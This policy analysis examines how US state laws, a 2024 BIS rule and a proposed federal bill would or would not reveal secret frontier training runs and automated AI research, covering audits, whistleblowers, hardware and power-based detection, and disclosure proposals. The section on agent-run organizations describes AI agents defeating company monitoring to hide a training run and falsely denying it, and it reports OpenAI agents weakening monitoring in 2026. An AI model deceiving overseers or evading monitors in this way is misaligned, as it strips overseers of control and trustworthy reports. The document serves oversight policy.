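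Under a US House of Representatives bill, verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would have to describe in each report any material limit on their access, and a senior assessor would have to certify that the report omits nothing material. The report would go to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it before Commerce saw it. A developer that refused access could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

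An organization could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That risk gives the organization good reason to look carefully. But its job would be to judge whether a company manages its risks adequately, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. It would find a secret model only if it asked the right questions while doing that job.

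According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these reviews would apply only to very large developers, whereas the June 2026 draft would have required them for all large developers. A start-up with rich backers and few customers would now need only the compliance audit.

The bill could also delay audits, because it would override state law on them. If Congress passed it in June 2027, Illinois might be unable to enforce its audit requirement from January 2028, while developers would have until June 2028 to hire a federal auditor.

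### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a project that a company has kept out of all its records. A run of 10^26 operations uses tens of thousands of chips, so a fair number of people usually know about it.

California's special whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A member of a safety team would qualify, but an engineer who schedules training jobs probably would not. The protection applies when these employees report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to the press or to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports.

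The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Other employees keep their rights to report violations under the state's general whistleblower law.

A secret training run is not itself a violation, because no state requires developers to report runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, never releases it and uses it for automated AI research. If the company's framework promises to assess every new frontier model and it skipped this one, an employee who reports the breach is clearly protected. If the company kept all its promises, a safety employee's protection would depend on the danger itself, and a general worry that the research is moving too fast might not be specific enough to qualify.

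Illinois uses the same definition of a covered employee as California and adds its emergency management agency to the list of those an employee can report to, but its protection is weaker in practice. In California, an employee who shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal wins unless the company proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The court can also award legal fees and order temporary relief. The Illinois section has none of these provisions. The act does not fine companies for retaliation or give private citizens a right to sue, so a dismissed employee would have to turn to the state's older Whistleblower Act.

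New York removed its whistleblower protection in the 2026 amendments. Cooley notes that the original section covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees, which made it broader than California's. The federal bill has no whistleblower section either, although the June draft did. California's ban on retaliation might survive the bill's override of state law, but if the override displaced the state's disclosure duties, employees would have few violations left to report.

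California and Illinois also require large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous complaints, with monthly updates to the person who complained and quarterly reports to officers and directors. The channel helps when managers are hiding something from the board, but not when the board has approved the secrecy.

There is no official count yet of how often employees have used the California protection. The attorney general's first annual report on their disclosures, due from January 1, 2027, will leave out complaints that never went beyond a company's internal channel.

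### Penalties for false statements

The state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk do not require prosecutors to prove that the company knew its statement was wrong, because an honest mistake is excused only if it was reasonable. The same standard applies to large developers' statements about how well they follow their own frameworks.

New York's original rule was narrower. It prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents the act required, according to the National Law Review. The amended act's ban covers all frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the act now follows California's approach.

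Under the federal bill, a false statement in a transparency report is a violation only if the company knew it was false. Suppose a company reports that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, when the test had crashed halfway and nobody had checked. California's attorney general could argue that the statement was unreasonable, but under the bill the company would not be liable unless someone there knew the truth. This requirement is a serious weakness because outsiders rarely have evidence of what a company knew, and because it gives executives a reason not to ask.

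The bill does not require knowledge for every violation. A large developer that put false information in its registration statement could owe $10,000 a day even if it did not know the information was false. A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for a material misrepresentation or omission in its response to a verification organization.

Most of these rules have little effect on a company that stays silent, because there is no statement to check. A company that claims to have assessed "all our frontier models" while concealing one has probably broken the California rule, but a careful lawyer would remove the word "all" to avoid this. The size of the fine matters less than the chance of getting caught. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine costs a company $100,000 on average.

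### What outsiders can see

Records of chip sales could show that a company that has reported nothing has enough hardware for a large run, which would give officials a reason to ask questions. But the records would name buyers rather than renters, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue more generally, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, that chip registries and location checks are not enough because officials also need to know what the chips are doing.

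A cloud company's billing records would reveal more, but a customer can split its work among several providers. If four providers each handled a quarter of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, each would see only 3 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Researchers cited by Rahman and Tajdari argue that providers could still detect this by sharing information, but only if each can recognize training on its own machines.

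Independent estimates of training compute depend on what companies reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first index in 2023. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and how people use the models.

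Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies they had scored before also did worse. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10^23 operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial company can disclose much more. xAI, which developed two of the three models with published estimates above 10^26, tied for last with 14. The index covers each company's flagship model, so even a perfect score would reveal nothing about a model that the company kept to itself.

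### Checking a declared training run

Researchers have proposed ways to check a developer's account without trusting it. An early one is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 idea of "training transcripts", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as snapshots of a model's weights saved during training. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether it leads from one snapshot to the next. This can expose a false account of a run, but not a run for which the developer hands over no transcript, unless the chips keep records that the developer can't alter. The 2025 paper therefore also discusses meters inside the chips that would count their activity.

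*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes another approach, in which a data center operator shows that most of its chip time went to permitted work, partly by letting inspectors re-run a sample of the declared jobs. The operator passes if the unexplained chip time would be too little for a prohibited run.

The largest companies could hide a reportable training run in a small fraction of their chip time. An H100 running at a third of its top 8-bit speed takes about 42 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold. A developer with a million H100s has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so a run at the threshold would use about 0.5% of them. Even if an inspector verified 99% of the company's chip time, the remaining 1% would be enough for two such runs. An operator could also hide a run by overstating how long its declared jobs took.

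Limiting the network is a way around this problem. If a group of chips has only slow links to the rest of the data center, those chips can't be part of a larger run, whatever work they do. That would suit a company that mainly serves customers, but it would also stop it from using those chips for legitimate training.

### Recognizing training from its physical traces

For the same amount of text, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari tested whether software could recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power use, temperature and memory use. They recorded each reading once per second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, inference and unrelated jobs such as cryptocurrency mining.

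Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for detecting training was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training, so a provider that screened 1,000 non-training jobs would have to look into about 30. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of training workloads newly disguised by an opponent who had studied an earlier version of it. It detected at least 99.6% of workloads in which several chips trained together, but the largest machines in the test had eight chips.

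The result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud company can rely on them because it controls the machines. But a developer that owns its data center could send a regulator false readings, unless the chips have tamper-resistant features, which Rahman and Tajdari leave to others to build.

A power meter outside the developer's control avoids that problem. During a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter would need to take only two readings a second.

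A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute sample would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the samples into one test of the whole day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The best disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples, but the daily test caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection indefinitely.

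In an experiment with a small model, however, the disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result, and another disguise took 267% more. If that held for large models, hiding a run of 10^26 operations would take at least 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Developers with the money might pay for the extra compute to keep a run secret, but it would slow them down.

The study's main weakness is that all its power data are simulated, because operators keep measurements from large sites private. Some legitimate work other than training, such as processing large batches of text, may also produce a pattern of power use similar to that of training.

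*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real measurements, but from only one chip. A verifier records the electric current while the chip does its permitted work, then looks for anything that does not match. The check flagged at least 99.9% of samples of undeclared training, including training that the operator had tried to hide, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method needs no examples of prohibited work, so an operator can't beat it merely by inventing a new disguise for training, because the current would still have to look like that of the declared work.

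The check depends on the quality of the first recording. If the verifier fails to record a permitted activity, the alarm goes off almost constantly, which at least shows that something is wrong. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the check may treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of failure. Kimpson tested a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

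These results are good enough to justify a trial at a real data center. But they would help enforce the American laws less than the accuracy figures suggest. AI developers train models all the time, so detecting training at their sites would be nothing unusual. Officials would also need a declaration of which runs to expect, as under BIS's 2024 draft, and a way to estimate the size of those runs. No state law or provision of the federal bill requires either the declaration or a meter for estimating size.

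### Security and secrecy

The main objection to outside checks is that they create new ways for secrets to leak. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack an auditor who has access to a developer's systems. Chip logs, even without any code, would show competitors which projects a company is prioritizing. For this reason, Illinois lets developers ban note-taking, and the federal bill exempts verification reports from public records requests.

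An auditor who can't keep copies will struggle to compare this year's records with last year's, or to defend a finding that the company disputes. This would be less of a problem for verification organizations than for ordinary auditors, because the bill would let developers impose only "narrowly tailored" limits on verification organizations.

Physical measurements reveal much less than an audit does. Rahman and Tajdari emphasize that their readings contain no weights, training data or code. Very detailed measurements can reveal more. In a 2022 study they cite, researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A meter that reads a whole site's power twice a second should reveal far less.

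For the biggest developers, the case for checks seems stronger than the security objection. These companies already trust thousands of employees, and often a landlord, with sensitive systems, so a few vetted auditors would add little risk. An auditor looking for an unreported run mostly needs the chip logs, the list of models and a chance to question the engineers, none of which requires access to the model weights.

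## Would the reports reveal an organization quietly training or improving its own AI?

A developer can obey every reporting law and still tell officials little about how quickly its AI is improving. The five situations below show what the reports would reveal under the 2024 proposed rule (had it taken effect), the state laws as of January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act bill (had Congress passed it). In each, the organization files what the law requires and answers truthfully, but announces nothing.

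Four of the situations involve a well-known developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over three years. It counts as large under the state laws and very large under the bill. The other involves an organization with little revenue, run mostly by AI agents on computing capacity rented from several providers. The table shows whether officials would learn of the activity from a report.

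| Situation | 2024 proposed rule | State laws, January 2027 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced run above 10^26 operations | Yes, usually before it starts | Not until release, unless a summary of internal-use risk mentions it | Same as the states, but a verification organization might report it |
| Better model through post-training | Only if the post-training alone exceeds 10^26 | At release, or perhaps in a summary | Same as the states, with possible help from verification |
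| Better methods, no larger run | Only if BIS asks | No | Only if verification happens to bring it out |
| Strong model for internal use only | The run, yes; the use, only if BIS asks | Perhaps, in a summary | Probably, in a summary or a verification report |
| Organization that AI agents mostly run | Yes for a run above 10^26, if the humans who file know of it | Only at release or after a critical safety incident | Only at release or after a critical safety incident |

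### An unannounced training run

BIS designed its rule for this situation. If the developer plans in March to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in the autumn, it has to list the run on April 15, and BIS can ask about the training, the weights and the safety tests before the run begins. The rule is weaker for a run that the developer decides on and finishes between two filing dates, because its preamble and text are inconsistent about finished runs.

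The run does not trigger a report under the state laws. Officials would hear of the model at release, or earlier if the developer mentioned it in a summary of internal-use risk. If the developer shelved the model, officials might never hear of it.

The bill doesn't require notice of a run either. A very large developer's verification organization would probably notice a job that occupies tens of thousands of chips, but it would not have to mention the run in its report to the Commerce Department.

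### Gains from post-training

Suppose the developer adds 9 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a model that took 4 × 10^26 to train. Under the literal text of the BIS rule, the new run is below the threshold, so the developer doesn't have to give notice. The state laws and the bill count both stages together, so the improved model is a frontier model. But the developer has to publish a report only when it releases the model, and only if the modification is substantial. The developer initially decides for itself whether it is.

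Post-training can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

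Neither model is among the three with published estimates above 10^26 operations. An improvement of that size may therefore have happened below the threshold in all three sets of rules. The public could see the improvement because OpenAI released o3. If OpenAI had kept the model private, and the estimates are right, none of these rules would have required a report on it.

### Better methods without a larger run

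None of the rules requires a developer to report a discovery, however much it improves the developer's models. The BIS rule comes closest, because BIS could ask any question of a company that had filed a notice, and MIRI had urged BIS to ask about new training methods.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much methods matter by training small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the improvement in data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the improvement in model design helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

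If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold. A model that needed 10^26 operations with 2019 methods would then need only about 2.3 × 10^24 with 2025 methods. The experiments were ten million times smaller than a run at the threshold, so the figure may not hold for large models, and it leaves out anything companies have kept secret. Still, it shows why officials who want to track progress need to know about results as well as operations.

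In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of results, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

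OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%. A later model, at about 0.76 (47%), was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

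METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then measured the pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

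The record does not distinguish better methods from larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR member who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks the jump has a more ordinary explanation. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of human research at once and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, some of the improvement came from large runs, and the BIS rule would have given officials notice of them.

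According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index, the MCI, show no break in trend to match the jump. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which pretraining loss does not measure. METR called this a hypothesis and published it in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

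Anthropic followed OpenAI by publishing its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, or to spend the wait finding better training methods.

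A required report of pretraining loss would therefore reveal much of the information about better methods that the rules don't cover, but it would not have distinguished o3 from GPT-4o. For now, officials have loss figures only because two companies chose to publish theirs.

### How much of the research AI does

Better methods would matter even more if AI systems were finding them, because each improved system could then help find the next improvement. The best evidence in 2026 comes from an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which had access to extensive private data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it found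 no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

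In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer doubts that AI agents doing research explain the speedup. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests this could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic reached later.

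This is a strong objection to treating the trend alone as proof of automated research, though METR also saw private evidence beyond the trend. The speedup came mostly from post-training if nostalgebraist is right, and mostly from AI doing research if METR is right. The state laws and the bill wouldn't require a developer to report either one.

Speeding up research is also different from automating it. Owen's 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes "No" based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. AI could still double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people chose what to try.

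*When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research center CSET on a July 2025 expert workshop, found experts divided over automated AI research. Some expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as an extension of existing software tools. CSET also observed that existing transparency laws do not focus on such research, so evidence about it depends on what companies choose to release.

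### A strong model for internal use

The BIS rule would have revealed an unreleased model if its training run exceeded 10^26 operations, because the duty to report did not depend on release. BIS would then have had to ask the company what it was doing with the model.

State officials could learn about the model from the summaries of catastrophic risk that large developers send them, usually every three months. If the developer finished the model just after sending one summary, the model could do research for three months before the next. If progress were twice as fast as before, those three months would bring as much progress as six months did earlier. The company might then report only that it had assessed internal use and found the risk low.

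Such a finding may be sincere and still open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15, 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could form that opinion only because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and other confidential data.

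The bill would require this kind of outside judgment for very large developers, since verification organizations would have to examine internal use. Until those organizations begin work, officials would have only the company's summary, as under the state laws. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and mostly test whether a company followed the rules, so an auditor could approve a summary without judging whether the model was dangerous.

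None of the rules requires an examination before a company starts using a model internally. In September 2026 a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The coalition also wrote in its letter (ARI, 2026) that companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. An advance examination would slow a company down, but a review after three months of use would come too late to prevent harm in the first week.

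### An organization that AI agents mostly run

Suppose a company has four human directors, $5 million in revenue and $400 million to spend. AI agents choose its experiments, write its code and rent its chips from three cloud providers. They train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keep improving it, but the company never sells access to the model.

The duty to report falls on the company, because an AI agent is not a legal person. Under the BIS rule, the duty to report a run depends only on the run's size, so renting from several providers doesn't change it.

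The state laws and the bill also treat the company as a frontier developer, but its revenue is too small for the "large" category in both. It would have to report only a critical safety incident or a release, and it would not face the states' ordinary fines for failing to do so.

It is harder to say what the company knows. The BIS rule requires a company to report a run in its notice if it plans to carry out the run within the next six months. If the agents settle on a run in April and the directors hear of it in July, it is unclear whether the company planned the run in April. When employees with authority over a project make a plan, it is natural to call it the company's plan, and an official could argue that the same applies to agents the company has put in charge. The directors could answer that nobody at the company knew. BIS's broad definition of "knowledge" might have covered directors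 who avoided asking, but the filing requirements don't use the word.

The deadlines for incident reports raise the same problem, because they start from what the developer has discovered or has reason to believe. Agents might hide a training run from the directors by defeating the company's monitoring. That deception could itself be a critical safety incident if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but only the agents would know of it. Because the deadline depends on human discovery, it could not start while the deception worked. Lawmakers could specify that a developer is treated as knowing whatever its AI systems have recorded, which would at least remove the excuse that nobody looked.

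If a director asks the agents whether they plan a large run and they falsely say no, the director could honestly sign a false filing. The filing is only as reliable as the agents' answer. Such a false answer is plausible because one of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in 2026 falsely denied doing so.

If the false statement concerned catastrophic risk, the states could argue that it was unreasonable to rely entirely on the agents, but the bill would excuse a director who did not know the truth. Lawmakers would do better to require the signer to check the answer against records that the agents do not control.

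At a third of an H100's top 8-bit speed, 2 × 10^26 operations take about 84 million chip-hours. In this example, a director who added up the cloud providers' three invoices would see that the company had bought enough computing for a reportable run, and could find out what it was for before signing.

A director who sees every invoice may still not understand the research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a definition under which people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By that standard, directors who don't understand the research have little oversight, and no filing about their company's compute would reveal this. Officials would have to ask about oversight directly.

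### Reports on automated AI research itself

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers file confidential quarterly reports on automated AI research, adapting the rules for publicly traded companies. If a material change occurred between reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering it. A developer that learned on a Monday that its agents had taken over most of its experiments would have to tell the government by Friday.

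ARI gives several reasons for singling out automated research. It could speed up every other risk, including progress toward biological weapons and cyberattacks, and could move faster than the review cycles for safety standards. Human oversight also shrinks as automation grows. The experts' dispute about runaway improvement depends on evidence that companies now hold and have reason to keep private, and ARI wants the government to be able to see that evidence as it accumulates.

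In the filings, the developer would report the share of compute that AI used autonomously in each of four broad categories of research work. ARI prefers this measure to estimates of how many researchers the AI replaces because an auditor can check it against records. Suppose agents working without human direction used 20% of a developer's compute for experiments in the spring and 45% in the summer. The summer filing would show the increase even if the developer had started no run above 10^26 operations.

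Each filing would also describe human review. ARI's test of meaningful oversight includes whether people can and do intervene before AI output goes into wider use, whether they have the information to verify a system's safety, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for them to assess properly. The developer would report the share of output that people examine. If agents made 10,000 changes to a company's code each day and staff read 200, the share would be 2%.

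ARI's scheme would fit the case of the company with four directors better than any existing rule. Coverage depends on training compute and spending, not on revenue. The developer would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework and keep internal records. The scheme would penalize failing to keep those records as well as knowingly making false statements, so the directors could not answer every question by saying that nobody had told them. It would protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and it would never penalize a truthful disclosure alone.

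In October ARI proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own technology to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). DiMolfetta (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026) connects the proposal's timing to a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that is shaping the government's relationship with developers. The White House had just unveiled the task force as the Super Intelligence Force (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

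According to ARI's page on Iskandar Haykel, an analyst who co-wrote the August blueprint, the reasoning behind an early warning system is that automated research could speed up progress so much that society could not adapt in time, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What the filings could measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The measures overlap heavily with ARI's, so Anthropic, at least, could probably file similar reports without creating new systems.

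*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log all its chip time in one database, recording the type of work, user, model and hours for each job. The company would then publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 66% of its compute for research to make models more capable when it is not trying to slow down, and 20% when it is.

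They argue that with extra auditing the error could stay around 6%, small enough to show a change of that size. The shares would still be too coarse to account for every training run, so they would not replace notices like those in the BIS rule.

The share of compute could mislead by itself. An agent that writes a clever ten-line change uses almost no chip time, while a routine experiment designed by a person may use a great deal. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task. O*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. This kind of tracking would show whether AI had moved from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Officials could also ask how a company divides its research spending between computing and salaries, which its accountants already know.

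None of these figures measures progress. If human researchers discovered a training method that halved the compute needed for a given model, the share of work done by AI would not change, and ARI's filings might contain nothing about the discovery. Adding pretraining loss and test scores from before and after post-training would capture much of this progress and help officials judge whether a rise in automation was speeding it up.

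### Objections to the filings

The rules that inspired ARI's proposal have a mixed record on AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which public companies use to announce important events. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news.

Confidential filings would give a company less reason to promote itself, since investors would never read them. But the company might still describe a change as immaterial to avoid attention from regulators. A fixed threshold would help, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of autonomous work. For a similar reason, Strauss and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on what counts as a material AI risk.

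Another dispute is over who should see the reports. ARI proposes publishing only annual aggregate figures and summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that made 23 recommendations on automated AI research in August 2026, generally prefers public disclosure, with some sensitive details shared only with the government. It argues in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that public information would also help scientists outside the companies work on alignment and security.

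METR's experience with Anthropic supports ARI's position on the most detailed evidence, because companies will not publish what would help a rival. Shares of compute and review rates seem much less sensitive, and Anthropic has already voluntarily published similar measures. Publishing them would also let outsiders question figures that officials had accepted.

IFP also has a broader worry about government power. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI labs had asked for the capacity to control the pace of automated research. It recommends specifying in advance which activities pose severe risks, and redirecting a company's resources only if the company crosses a threshold. IFP supports a transparency law but warns against building a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. Reports alone give officials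 little power to stop a company, so this objection applies more strongly to the emergency orders in ARI's blueprint, which could halt development for 72 hours without a court's approval.

ARI's filings would also share the compute threshold's weakness. A well-funded company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations would owe no filing, even if its agents did nearly all its research. Sustained, large-scale autonomous research should require a filing regardless of the size of the company's largest model. A law could set the trigger at $100 million a year in research compute, including training, experiments and running agents. Companies could calculate this from their bills, and the rule would apply whether or not they had customers.
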